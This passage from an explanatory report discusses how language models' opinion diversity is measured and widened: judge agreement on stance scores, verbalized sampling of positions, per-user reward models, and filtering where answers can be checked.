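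An error rate of 5% would be good by current standards, since most models in the PERSPECTRA tests did no better when matching opinions to a side of a debate. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between the average stance score from three model judges and human ratings of 100 responses. These responses came from the condition in which the judges agreed least, so the correlation may be higher for ordinary text. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports much closer agreement among three judges, at 0.82 and 0.91 for its two kinds of prompt, where 1 is perfect. But agreement dropped to 0.53 for the subset of template-based prompts about sharing an opinion, and judges that agree can still make the same mistake.

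Balanced answers are easy to misclassify. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges a clearly left-leaning response, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The average scores were 50, −62 and 15.5, so the judges placed the balanced response somewhat to the left. Balanced answers should have their own group, or they will be counted as support for one side.

### Asking for the positions directly

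If a model can list the positions on a question, a researcher may not need permissive sampling and would have much less noise to filter. Verbalized sampling asks the model for several responses at once and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues' standard prompt requests five responses, and a variant requests only those with a probability below 10%. For stories, poems and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time.

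They argue that a model whose training has narrowed its answers still gives the most typical response to any request, but when the request is for a distribution, the most typical response is varied. Models asked to name a US state kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet also had to give probabilities, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

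Jang and colleagues tested a nearly identical method on opinions. They asked GPT-4o how the public would answer each of 100 survey questions and measured the total variation distance from the real results. The distance averaged 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the model answered as 100 separate personas. In a simpler test, the model also described a distribution more accurately than it sampled from one. When told to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, but it could state the correct split when asked for the distribution.

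An average distance of 0.22 is a large improvement, but still too great to show whether a stance has a share of 1%, 4% or 10%.

Asking for a plain list may work just as well for finding positions as asking for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain list and 87.2% when it added probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92.4% with a plain list and 93.8% with probabilities.

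Both kinds of list show which views a model can describe, not how often its answers express them. A model might assign 30% to compulsory voting based on polls, yet defend it in only 4.3% of its answers. It may also invent positions to fill the list, so the researcher still has to check whether anyone holds them. Other prompts that ask for variety can add noise. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or unexpected metaphors, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, but the share of responses that fitted no recognisable idea rose from 20% to 39–45% under the strongest prompts.

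### A reward model for each user

A single reward model scores answers the same way for everyone, even when people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of users and the other by 49%. Always showing the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while showing each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time.

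Their solution is to learn a set of features that all users share and give each user h a separate set of weights:

$$r_h(x,y)=\sum_{j} w_{h,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

A feature φ might capture anything that distinguishes people's choices, such as a text's formality. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights w from a few comparisons. It could then give a supporter of compulsory voting texts that defend it, even if most users dislike those texts.

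A model can learn features that matter to a small group only if its training data includes comparisons made by people from that group. Barreto and colleagues prove that their bound on the model's error shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, but not when the number of raters is fixed, however many comparisons each rater makes.

Personal rewards also can't select an answer that the model never wrote. The method serves users' preferences rather than showing the range of positions. If each user sees only answers that suit them, opponents of compulsory voting may never see the case for it.

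### Where answers can be checked

Some rare answers should be removed. If 4.3% of a model's samples give 17 × 24 as 418, a filter should discard all of them, since the product is 408. Ordinary filtering works well on such questions because the scorer should score the correct answer highest.

Voting helps if the correct answer is the most common one. If 60% of samples are correct and the rest agree on one wrong answer, a vote over five samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85% of the time. If only 4.3% of samples are correct, voting almost always discards the correct answer. An exact check, such as running a program against a complete set of tests, works regardless of how common an answer is. At the same 4.3% rate, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one correct answer in 50 samples. Reward models are less dependable, even on tasks that have a correct answer, and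 *Tail Competition* shows they can need far more samples than an exact check to reach the same accuracy.

Many opinions also rest on checkable claims. A defence of compulsory voting might include the claim that turnout rose after Australia introduced it in 1924. A filter can test that claim against the records and reject the text if the claim is false, without scoring the conclusion that voting should be compulsory.
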